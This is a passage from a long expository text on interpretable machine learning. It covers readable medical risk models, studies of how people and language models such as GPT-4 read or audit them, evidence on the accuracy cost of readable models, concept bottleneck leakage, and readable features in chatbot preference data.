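Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. The third experiment fits this explanation, because its participants had priced every apartment before they saw the model. So does the fourth, in which a red message told half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the message, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, though it may not have vanished, since an experiment of this size could easily miss a true gap of 0.17.

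The researchers also suggest that people stuck too closely to their earlier guesses about the model's price. Those who understood the formula guessed correctly that it would give a high price, and that number was still on the screen when they made their own estimate. Those who saw no formula assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the gap remained.

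"Too much information" is also an odd explanation for the fourth experiment, whose formula had two weights and a constant. Perhaps people find a price more convincing when they can see how it adds up. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Too much information is a more plausible explanation for the eight-input formula, because in the first two experiments the people who saw it were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned that comparison, however.

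The participants were lay people paid a fixed fee of $1 to $2.50, and they probably knew less about apartments than a doctor knows about pneumonia. The researchers tested one model in one domain, and they acknowledge that data scientists or medical experts might behave differently.

A more important limit is that the participants were asked to price apartments, not to look for faults in the formula. The researchers did look for faults and easily found one. They explain that they designed the unusual apartments after seeing that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and that this would have been harder with a black box. The same few numbers that helped the researchers find this fault hindered the participants who were trying to use the model. For the probation service, this suggests that showing every officer the weights would have helped less than assigning one competent person to read them.

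### What professionals miss

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists use InterpretML, the software for EBMs, and SHAP, a post-hoc method that splits a prediction into contributions from the inputs. The researchers began with six pilot interviews about common problems in data scientists' work. They then gave data scientists displays of data with planted problems, watched 11 of them use the tools, and surveyed 197.

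In a student summary, Jude (2020) reports that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. Some of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Someone who trusts a SHAP display too much may misunderstand the model, because the display can misrepresent it. An EBM's curves show the model exactly, so the mistake there is to assume that a faulty model describes the world accurately.

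Professionals do notice some faults. The data scientists who tried out GAM Changer had noticed some in their own models, but nobody counted the faults they had missed.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports on interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used a different tool. Most could answer questions with it, but they struggled with background ideas such as prior class probabilities (how common each outcome is before anyone looks at the inputs). An EBM's baseline contains this information, and a reader who forgets the baseline will badly misjudge what a curve means for a patient.

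Even the people who built a model can misread it. In their study of hospital readmission, Caruana and colleagues write that six terms triple one patient's odds of readmission, but those terms add just over 1.5 to the patient's risk score, which multiplies the odds by more than four. The researchers also describe another patient's input, labelled "malignant adenomatous neoplasm", as a benign tumour. These slips don't affect the model's predictions, but they occurred in a discussion of only 18 curves, and the model has 4,456 terms.

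### Reading 4,456 terms

The readmission model predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. It has 3,956 inputs, including test results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. If each input has its own curve, the model's other 500 terms are for pairs of inputs, out of more than 7.8 million possible pairs.

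*DNAMite* (2024), a paper on a related kind of additive model, calls a model a glass box if a collection of simple plots completely describes it. That definition sets no limit on the number of plots. Caruana and colleagues likewise claim that people can fully understand the readmission model, both for single patients and as a whole. But their paper also says that with many terms "it becomes infeasible for experts to examine all terms carefully". At one minute per term, reading the pneumonia model would take about an hour and reading the readmission model would take 74 hours, not counting time to compare curves or look up drugs.

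The paper's solution is to have the software rank the terms for each patient by how much they raise or lower that patient's risk. It shows the top six for each of three patients. The first patient has a 93% predicted chance of readmission, which is a risk score of about +2.6. The baseline is about −2.3, so all the terms together add about 4.9. The six shown add only 1.5, so more than two thirds of the increase comes from terms the reader doesn't see. The paper itself says that six terms can't fully explain a prediction.

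The ranking would also hide a fault like the asthma one, because the top six terms are those that raise the patient's predicted risk most. A term that wrongly lowers the predicted risk would be at the opposite end of the list, so someone searching for such faults should start from the bottom.

Overlapping inputs make faults harder to notice. The first patient's four largest terms are for the number of hospital stays over their whole history and over the past 12, six and three months. Each adds between 0.21 and 0.31 to the log-odds, which looks modest, but together they add 1.1, which triples the odds. If the model had learned something false about people who are often in hospital, the mistake could be spread over four curves, none of which would look alarming.

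Caruana and colleagues suggest several measures for finding the most important terms in the whole model, such as how far the AUC falls without a term or the largest contribution the term can make for any patient. The largest contribution is better for finding dangerous patterns, because a term that affects 200 patients out of 200,000 barely changes the AUC, however wrong it is for those 200.

The paper reports one pattern that resembles the asthma case. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many of these patients are on dialysis and see hospital staff once or twice a week. If this regular care keeps them from being readmitted, a hospital that reduced their visits because of the low score would repeat the mistake from the asthma case.

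At this size, "fully inspectable" means that a person can look up any term and recompute any prediction exactly, even if nobody has read the whole model. A doctor who is worried about dialysis patients can find the relevant curves in minutes, which a black box would not allow. But the doctor has to be worried about them first, and the asthma discovery was valuable because nobody had to suspect asthma beforehand.

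### GPT-4 reads the pneumonia curves

Language models can read more terms than any person has time for. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, tried this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They fitted an EBM to the pneumonia records and wrote out each curve as a list of intervals, with the model's value and error bounds for each. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, so they gave it one curve at a time and asked for a summary and anything surprising. They then gave GPT-4 its own summaries and asked it to list and rank the surprises in the whole model.

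The list covers heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin (a blood protein), immature white blood cells, creatinine and sodium. Some entries are good. For creatinine, GPT-4 pointed out that predicted risk falls at very high levels, and suggested that there might be few such patients or that they might receive more aggressive care.

Other entries are less convincing. GPT-4 called it surprising that risk falls as systolic blood pressure rises, because high blood pressure is dangerous. But very low blood pressure is a well-known danger in hospital patients, as the paper notes elsewhere, so a doctor would expect at least part of that curve. For heart rate, GPT-4 picked out a drop between 170 and 200 beats a minute. It did not mention the most certain fault in the earlier model, which is that the records contain no rates from 40 to 120. GPT-4 had little chance of finding this fault, because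 the text format shown in the paper gives no patient counts.

Asthma isn't on the list, and neither are chronic lung disease or chest pain.

### Wrong answers that the researchers accepted

Lengerich and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old. It found the right value on the age curve, +0.29, converted it directly into a probability and answered 57.2%. This leaves out the model's baseline. Adding the baseline of −2.2 from the 2015 paper gives a score of −1.91 and a risk of about 13%. Lengerich and colleagues call the 57.2% answer correct because the lookup and the conversion are right. It should have looked wrong immediately for an ordinary 82-year-old, since only 11% of patients in the database died.

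A second answer also leaves out the baseline, and it adds an arithmetic error. Asked how much risk rises over a five-year increase in age, GPT-4 converted scores of 0.216 and 0.29 into 53.8% and 57.2%, a rise of 3.4 points. The first figure should be 55.4%, which makes the rise 1.8 points without the baseline. With the baseline, it is less than one point. The paper describes GPT-4's answer as factually correct but incomplete.

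Experts in this kind of model accepted both wrong answers, even though a person can check them with a pocket calculator. This is a warning about the plan to have a language model read a transparent model and a person verify the answers.

### Reading or remembering?

The pneumonia records have never been public, but papers about models built from them have. Lengerich and colleagues accept that GPT-4 may have learned from those papers, so if it had flagged asthma, nobody could have been sure whether the answer came from the curve or from the papers. The absence of asthma from the list suggests that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating the famous case, but the system was meant to find such patterns and missed this one.

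Language models can invent surprises. When the researchers asked the older GPT-3.5 for surprises without giving it any model, it produced five, each with a score and an explanation. Three concerned smoking, season and length of stay, none of which is among the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data. Asked the same question, GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to look at.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested this more directly by altering the curves. They swapped the values for men and women in a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. GPT-4 described the swapped version accurately and called it counterintuitive. They also inverted a model that identifies a species of iris from a famous dataset. GPT-4 described this model accurately too, but in the passage they quote, it made only a general suggestion to consult biologists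 and did not warn that the model was inverted. Describing a model accurately is a separate ability from noticing its faults, which matters more here. Bordt and colleagues call these experiments far from conclusive.

They also measured basic reading skills on 31 curves from several datasets:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a value from a curve | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
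| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described nine of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling. Bordt and colleagues excuse most of these errors as near misses. That is too generous when the goal is to find faults, because a reader needs to notice small dips in a rising curve, such as the fall in risk after age 100. The paper judges the usefulness of GPT-4's comments by one clinician's favourable opinion of one answer.

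### Planted faults and false alarms

Later tests used systems whose workings the researchers knew. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) asked language models to work out hidden programs, equations and formal languages from their behaviour. Human experts who examined some of the worst failures found that the language model had often either overlooked part of the system or described something more complicated than was there. In an audit, these errors would mean missed faults and false alarms, respectively.

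*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) measured both on medical models. Liu and Yang trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial, two of them EBMs, and made 24 copies with one planted fault each. A fault could be a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in a curve. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which ones had faults. It could only submit invented patients and receive predictions, and it did not see the curves even for the EBMs, so the study tested querying a model rather than reading it.

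GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits (96%). The three audits of each model always gave the same result, so there are effectively only 24 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, GPT-6 Astra listed the planted fault first.

The audits also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real but small steps, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model. Of the 24 audits of the eight models without planted faults, 21 listed at least one problem. In 11 audits, the first problem listed could not be found. EBMs produced the longest lists because their curves consist of steps. They averaged 22.5 problems per audit, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression.

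A list of reported faults helps the person who has to act on it when a real fault comes first. But when the model is sound, the first fault may be invented, and the list doesn't show whether it is real. Liu and Yang recommend having a program check each report against the model before anyone reads it.

They also tested whether the 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra listed in the eight models without planted faults held in patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% did, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. After a check on the training data removed the weakest relationships, 33% of the rest held. An ordinary statistical search did about as well, at 30%, and found most of the same relationships. Lengerich and colleagues had not used new patients to test any of the surprising patterns GPT-4 reported.

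Liu and Yang wrote a short program that found all 24 planted faults. The comparison favours the program, because they knew which kinds of fault to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of fault, so the study doesn't show what the model would find without that hint.

The planted faults were also large. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest reversal, which affected a risk factor that changed the log odds by 0.29 on average. In the EBM that researchers later fitted to the pneumonia records, asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, a smaller change of 0.22 in the log odds.

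## How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

A hospital gains little from being able to read a model if the model predicts much worse than the black box it replaced. The 2015 pneumonia paper presents the rejection of the neural nets as giving up accuracy for readability. Many researchers assume that this trade-off is always necessary, which Rudin calls a myth.

Her claim covers only structured data, which fit in a table with a row for each person, and the columns must be meaningful individually, as age and number of prior arrests are. On such data, she writes, complex models such as neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a rule list, once an analyst has prepared the inputs. A boosted-tree model, like an EBM, is a sum of many small decision trees, but each of its trees can use any number of inputs.

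Rudin also objects to the usual evidence for a trade-off. A chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but its axes have no units and it isn't based on data. Researchers also tend to compare algorithms on a fixed dataset, which leaves out any gains from correcting the data after reading a model. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly.

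We can't tell how often this happens from one participant's account of one project. But the missing heart rates in the pneumonia records are the kind of error she means. Someone who notices they are missing can ask the hospitals for the real values, which might help more than a better algorithm.

### Many equally good models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer an explanation for why simple models so often keep up. For most datasets there is no single best model, only a large number that are about equally good. They call these the Rashomon set, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently:

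Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and L(f) is the error of model f on the training data. The model f* has the lowest error in the class, and θ is the extra error the analyst will accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the Rashomon set.

Suppose a class has a million models and 20,000 of them are good enough, a ratio of 2%. If 500 of the million are simple enough to read, and each is as likely to be good enough as any other model, then at least one of the 500 is almost certain to be good enough. If the ratio were 0.1%, the chance that at least one is good enough would be only 39%.

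This argument can fail because readable models are not a random sample, and all 500 could be too crude. To prove that a good simple model exists, Semenova and colleagues have to assume that the simple class of models can closely approximate the complex one, which an analyst with a new dataset doesn't know. As a quick test, they suggest fitting several standard algorithms. If these score about the same, the set of accurate models is probably large, and it is worth searching for a readable one, though the search can take far more computing time than fitting a black box. The eight methods that researchers compared on the original pneumonia records would have passed this test easily.

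The later paper *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the ratio tends to be large in medicine, criminal justice and lending. Outcomes in these fields are noisy, so two people with identical records often fare differently. A flexible model learns some of the noise and then predicts poorly for new people, so analysts move to simpler classes of model, where a larger share of the models are good. If this is right, readable models should do well at predicting what happens to people and worse at predicting physical measurements that the inputs determine almost exactly.

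### The case for black boxes

Critics of Rudin's claim can point out that if a class of models contains every readable model and others besides, its best member must be at least as accurate as the best readable one. With enough data, a good flexible algorithm should find any pattern a readable model could capture, plus patterns the readable form can't express, so a readable model can at best match its accuracy.

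Black boxes are also still improving. The newest kind for tables is the tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables. It takes the whole training set as input each time it makes predictions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared one of these, TabPFN-3, with CatBoost, a boosted-tree program that had been the strongest conventional method. TabPFN-3 had the higher average AUC on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults. A readable model that matched the best black box of 2018 may therefore be less accurate than the best one today.

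Even a small gap in accuracy matters if a model scores millions of people. Meeting the condition that inputs be meaningful also takes a lot of work, because someone first has to turn an X-ray into an entry such as "fluid around the lungs". And a model can be as accurate as a black box and readable in form but too large for anyone to read, like the hospital readmission model with its 4,456 terms.

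These are good arguments, but the mathematical one says nothing about the size of the gap. Only comparisons on real data can settle that.

### Reoffending

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compared readable models with black boxes on criminal records from Florida and Kentucky. Several readable models predicted reoffending as accurately as the black boxes, and more accurately than COMPAS and the Arnold PSA, a score that American courts use before trial. Some were small enough to print as a simple table. According to the paper, models might be more accurate if analysts trained them separately for each place and kept them up to date, so using an old model, or one built for another place, may reduce accuracy more than choosing a readable one.

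In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) did find trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and readability using parole data from Georgia, and no model was consistently best. The two findings are compatible, because whether researchers find a trade-off can depend on which readable models they try. One good readable model is enough to refute the claim that a loss is unavoidable, even if other readable models perform poorly.

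### Benchmarks on many tables

The broadest test is *TabArena*, by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, kept the 51 that met their standards, and ran 16 algorithms on them. They rated the algorithms by Elo, a chess rating system based on how often one competitor beats another.

The EBM came 11th of the 16, ahead of random forests and far ahead of linear models, but behind all the leading boosted trees and neural networks. Its rating was 1292 and the top network's was 1569, which implies that the network would beat it on about 83% of datasets. At first sight, this counts against Rudin's claim.

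But Elo counts wins and ignores their size. The AUCs for individual datasets give a different impression, at least where the task is to predict what people will do:

| Dataset | Records | Linear model | EBM | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Data scientists changing jobs | 19,158 | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| Online shop deliveries | 10,999 | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.744 |
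| Marketing campaign | 2,240 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.919 |
| "Is this a good customer?" | 1,723 | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.746 |
| Fitness club | 1,500 | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.819 |

The EBM trails the best black box by at most 0.013 and beats it once. On two further datasets, about bank marketing and blood donors, it trails by 0.003 and 0.013. These comparisons slightly favor the black boxes, because the last column shows whichever of more than a dozen black boxes did best on the test data, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

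The EBM seems to give up much more accuracy on physical measurements. On a dataset of the noise that aircraft wing sections make in different conditions, its typical error is 1.94, compared with 1.07 for the best black box and 4.74 for the linear model. The noise probably depends on several conditions jointly, and an EBM can combine only two inputs at a time. This pattern is what we would expect if the argument about noisy outcomes is right, but a handful of datasets is weak evidence for it.

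TabArena also can't test Rudin's point about cleaning data, because every algorithm got the same table and nobody improved the data after inspecting a model.

In two papers from 2026, the EBM was about as accurate as less readable models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* compared six methods on 40 datasets. On the 24 real-world ones, the average AUC was 0.9080 for the EBM and 0.9094 for LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* tested nine alternatives to an EBM at identifying heart disease from survey answers. The EBM scored 0.8430 and the best alternative, a tabular foundation model, scored 0.8440. The EBM was no worse than any competitor by the study's preset standard, which treated differences below 0.005 as negligible. It also took a tenth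 of a second to process 88,413 people, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The high accuracy that some earlier studies reported came from inputs that gave away the answer, which had more effect than the choice of algorithm.

All these near-ties involve EBMs, which can be very large. The 40-dataset paper mainly presents a more compact readable model with a limit on its complexity. One version trailed the EBM by 0.014 on average, ten times the gap between the EBM and LightGBM, and did worse on 29 of the 40 datasets. However, the average includes 16 datasets that are not real-world data. So for tables about people, using a readable model gives up very little accuracy, but using one short enough to read in an afternoon may give up noticeably more. The recidivism results are the main exception, and those datasets have few useful inputs.

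### From an AUC gap to missed cases

To picture an AUC gap of 0.002, suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 will deteriorate overnight, and wants a model to raise an alarm for those 1,000. It sets each model's threshold so that 10% of the other 9,000 patients trigger a false alarm. This hypothetical example uses the AUCs from the loan data.

If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

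share of cases caught = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.28 is the point that 10% of a standard bell curve exceeds.

| Model | AUC | Cases caught | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best black box | 0.867 | 615 | 385 |
| EBM | 0.865 | 610 | 390 |
| Linear model | 0.841 | 552 | 448 |

The best model misses 385 patients. The EBM misses five more, and the linear model misses 63 more. Five is small next to 385, but in a country with 200,000 such cases a year, the EBM would miss 1,000 more patients than the best model.

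A single harmful pattern can do far more damage than that. In the invented pneumonia hospital, acting on the asthma term killed 15 of 1,000 patients, which would be 150 of 10,000. If reading the EBM prevents even one mistake of that size, the benefit far outweighs the five missed cases. But the missed cases are certain, while the benefit depends on someone finding the pattern.

### When the raw inputs mean nothing

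None of these comparisons covers images or text. A weight on one pixel's brightness would tell a doctor nothing, and the same pixel might show a rib in one patient and a lung in another. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have a major advantage in computer vision and that "interpretable" is much harder to define there. She still argues that designers can make such networks readable in some ways without losing accuracy.

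One approach is the concept bottleneck model, which splits the calculation in two. An opaque network first looks at the image and gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of a list of named concepts, such as "fluid around the lungs" or "enlarged heart". A readable layer, often a logistic regression, then uses only these scores:

risk score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each c is a concept score and each w is its weight. To train the network, people have to label the concepts in thousands of images as well as record the outcomes. A doctor can then read the weights, correct a concept score that looks wrong, and see how the prediction changes.

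The name comes from the narrow passage between the two parts. Anything in the image that isn't on the list should not be able to affect the prediction. This makes the model easier to check, but it also discards useful information, so the model will be less accurate than an ordinary network unless the list covers nearly everything that matters to the prediction.

### Leakage

In practice, a concept score can take many values, and the differences between them can encode information about the image that is unrelated to the concept. Researchers call this leakage.

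An invented model predicts whether a patient will die, using a constant of −4 and a weight of 5 on fluid around the lungs. Two patients have the same amount of fluid. One had an X-ray in the radiology department, and the other was too ill to leave the ward, so staff used a portable machine. The images look slightly different, and the network has learned to detect the difference.

| X-ray machine | Does a radiologist see fluid? | Fluid score | Risk score | Predicted risk |
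|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes | 0.7 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Portable | Yes | 0.9 | +0.5 | 62% |

The final layer shows that fluid raises the risk, which is sensible. But the 24-point difference between these patients comes entirely from the machine, which isn't on the list. Checking the concept scores would not expose this either, because both are above 0.5 and both patients do have fluid. If another hospital used portable machines for everyone, the model would overestimate the risk of its healthier patients.

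Leakage is most likely when developers train both parts together to predict the outcome. The type of machine helps predict death, and the network can pass that information on only through the concept scores. Training the network on the concept labels alone removes the reward for doing so, although the network might still give higher fluid scores to portable images.

Developers can test for leakage by refitting the readable layer with the radiologists' yes-or-no answers instead of the network's scores. If the scores predict deaths clearly better than the radiologists' answers do, they must contain something besides the concepts. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the final layer would stop this particular leak, since both patients would then get the same prediction. Some leakage could remain if the network tended to answer "yes" to borderline cases on portable images. Both changes remove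 information that was helping the model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at the AUC will prefer the version that leaks.

### Features that a language model describes

A list of concepts written in advance can't include a pattern that nobody thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find the features and then a language model to name them.

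They studied the data that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. Each record contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a person preferred. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), also drew readable principles out of such data to detect biases, by prompting a language model. Movva and colleagues work in three steps:

1. A network converts each response into a long list of numbers, and the researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses this difference through 32 features, of which only about four are active for any pair of responses.
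2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis".
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that people prefer a response, after allowing for its length.

Across seven datasets, a logistic regression on the 32 features reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with an average of 0.766 for a black box trained directly on the text. The gap of 0.094 is nearly 50 times the gap between the EBM and the best black box on the loan data, so the readable model gives up a lot of accuracy here. That may not matter for studying a dataset, since nobody has to use the readable model to make decisions.

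The most worrying pattern was in data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. A response that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, the largest effect in that dataset. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found chatbots correctly refusing toxic requests, while people overwhelmingly preferred the competing response, which often supplied unsafe content. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people had the opposite preference. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may be training a chatbot on contradictory signals.

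In a third dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, even though 75% of the judges placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The correlation is real but has the same kind of fault as the asthma term, because a chatbot that learned it might avoid sustainability when someone does need to hear about it.

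### Testing the repair

Movva and colleagues repaired the LMArena data by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model, which scores responses to guide a chatbot's training. On a standard safety test, where guessing would get 25% right, its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its results on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not measurably change.

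This repair has better evidence behind it than most repairs in the medical cases, because the researchers tested the result on separate data with correct answers. But the repaired reward model is still wrong more than half the time. The repair also resembles the suggestion to relabel every asthmatic as having died, since the new labels record what the developers think people should have preferred instead of what they did prefer. Relabeling is easier to defend here because developers want a safe chatbot rather than an accurate forecast of users' votes.

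Other researchers had already found that training on LMArena data made models less safe. Movva and colleagues traced the problem to particular records, which made the repair possible. They report that the earlier prompting method missed this pattern, though they ran that comparison themselves.

### Are the descriptions right?

If a feature's description is wrong, the readable layer is misleading in the same way as a leaking concept score, so Movva and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways.

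First, a second language model read 300 new pairs for each feature and judged which response fitted the description better. The researchers kept a description only if these judgements were significantly correlated with the feature's actual values. This test is fairly lenient. By a rough calculation that corrects for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would pass, and a description that weak accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. Many of the descriptions that passed may have had much higher correlations.

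The second check used one dataset in which people had explained their choices in writing. A language model compared each explanation with the four active features and found at least one match in 60.4% of cases. With four inactive features chosen at random, it found a match in 33.3% of cases. The features clearly capture some of people's real reasons, but the high rate of chance matches suggests that the comparison was lenient.

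Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted preferences and rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. These ratings show that the descriptions make sense to experts, but a wrong description could also make sense to them.

Movva and colleagues call the descriptions incomplete and a starting point for further study, and they caution that the features may not cause people's preferences.

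### What a reader can inspect

In both kinds of system, a person can read the entire last layer. They can look up the weight on "refuses user's request" or "fluid around the lungs" and recompute the prediction from the scores. But they have to trust the step that turns the raw text or image into those scores. For the preference data, that step includes the network that turns text into numbers, the autoencoder, and the language models that write and check the descriptions. Each description is a post-hoc explanation of an opaque feature, so Rudin's objection to such explanations fully applies.

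Some models for tabular data now have the same division. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of tabular foundation models so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training records. On 55 datasets, the modified models did about as well as existing tabular foundation models. For a patient with asthma, a doctor could see which past patients the prediction relied on and notice that they were mostly asthmatics who had survived. But an opaque network still determines which past patients are treated as similar, and the model has no asthma term to find or change.

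A reader can partly check the opaque step by looking at examples. Movva and colleagues did this for refusals by reading the pairs where the feature was strongest. Those pairs, more than the description, showed people choosing unsafe answers. For the X-ray model, a radiologist would have to compare images with the same amount of fluid but different scores, and then notice which machine had taken them.

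## Could testing a black box have found the same faults?

Some people argue that nobody needs a readable model, because testers can still check a network they can't read. They can give it data on invented patients and look at the predictions, change one input at a time, try it on data from new places, and count its errors by group.

### Flipping the asthma input

The team that rejected the pneumonia nets could have tested them for the asthma pattern. For every patient in the records, a tester gets two predictions from the net, one with asthma marked as present and one with it marked as absent, and leaves everything else alone. The effect of asthma is the average difference in the risk score:

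Δ = (1/n) Σ [ s(xᵢ, asthma = 1) − s(xᵢ, asthma = 0) ]

Here n is the number of patients, xᵢ is the net's other inputs for patient i, and s is the log odds. For the logistic regression in the invented hospital, the two scores are −2.94 and −1.99, so Δ is −0.95, exactly the asthma weight. A net has no single asthma weight, but the test gives a comparable number, and its minus sign should worry a doctor just as much.

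The tester doesn't need to suspect asthma either, because they can test every input. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs and 4,352 test patients. Testing two values of each input for every patient takes about 400,000 predictions, which a modern computer can finish in seconds. The doctors would get one number for each input, or a curve for inputs such as age that need more than two values.

This weakens the team's reason for rejecting the nets, which was that they might contain patterns nobody would know to look for. A tester who flipped every input would have found the imagined pattern about pregnancy if a net had learned it and pregnancy was among its inputs. Liu and Yang's short program found their planted faults just by sending queries, which supports this, although they had specified what kinds of fault it should look for.

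Flipping an input works less well when its effect depends on other inputs. Suppose a fifth of the patients tested have a fever, and asthma lowers a net's risk score by 1.6 for them but raises it by 0.4 for the rest. The average effect is zero, so a tester who looks only at averages will miss the pattern. In a GA2M with a term for asthma and fever, a reader could see it on a heat map. In a net, the effect may depend on three or more inputs. A computer can test all 15,180 groups of three, but no doctor will read that many results, so someone has to choose which ones to look at.

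Flipping a feature can also create patients who couldn't exist. If the tester adds asthma but leaves the patient's disease count unchanged, the net receives a combination that wasn't in its training data, and its prediction may mean little.

The other two methods would probably have missed the asthma pattern, because the model's predictions for asthmatics were correct for the care they received. Counting errors by group would not have revealed it, and the model would also have done well in tests at any other hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care.

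### X-ray networks at other hospitals

Testing a model at a new hospital is better at exposing faults when the model has learned something peculiar to the old one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a network that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its nearly seven million weights make it a black box. They had 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

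| Test images | AUC after training on both hospitals | AUC after training on that hospital alone |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | – |
| Mount Sinai | 0.805 | 0.802 |
| NIH | 0.733 | 0.750 |
| Indiana | 0.815 | – |

The network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The middle rows are more revealing, and they require no data from a new hospital. When tested only on patients from Mount Sinai or only on patients from the NIH, the network was about as good as one trained there alone. Its apparent advantage came from comparing patients across the two hospitals.

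About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. If we randomly pick one image with pneumonia and one without from the combined collection, the first will be from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all those pairs right, plus half of the 25% in which both images come from the same hospital. That gives an AUC of about 0.86 using only the hospital each image came from. When Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on the test images, its AUC was 0.861.

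The researchers also trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A network can therefore identify the hospital from an image, but this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so. To test that, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. With an equal division, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana, so it was clearly using the hospital as a shortcut.

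The researchers discovered this without reading the model's weights, but their tests didn't identify every cue. Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with black and white reversed, and the researchers noticed this only when they looked through images by hand.

Zech and colleagues also describe a fault that testing at new hospitals could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would do well at any hospital that treats patients this way, but miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who need a diagnosis. As with asthma, treatment affects the data in a similar way at every hospital.

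These networks are eight years old, but newer ones have also had trouble with unfamiliar data. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution.

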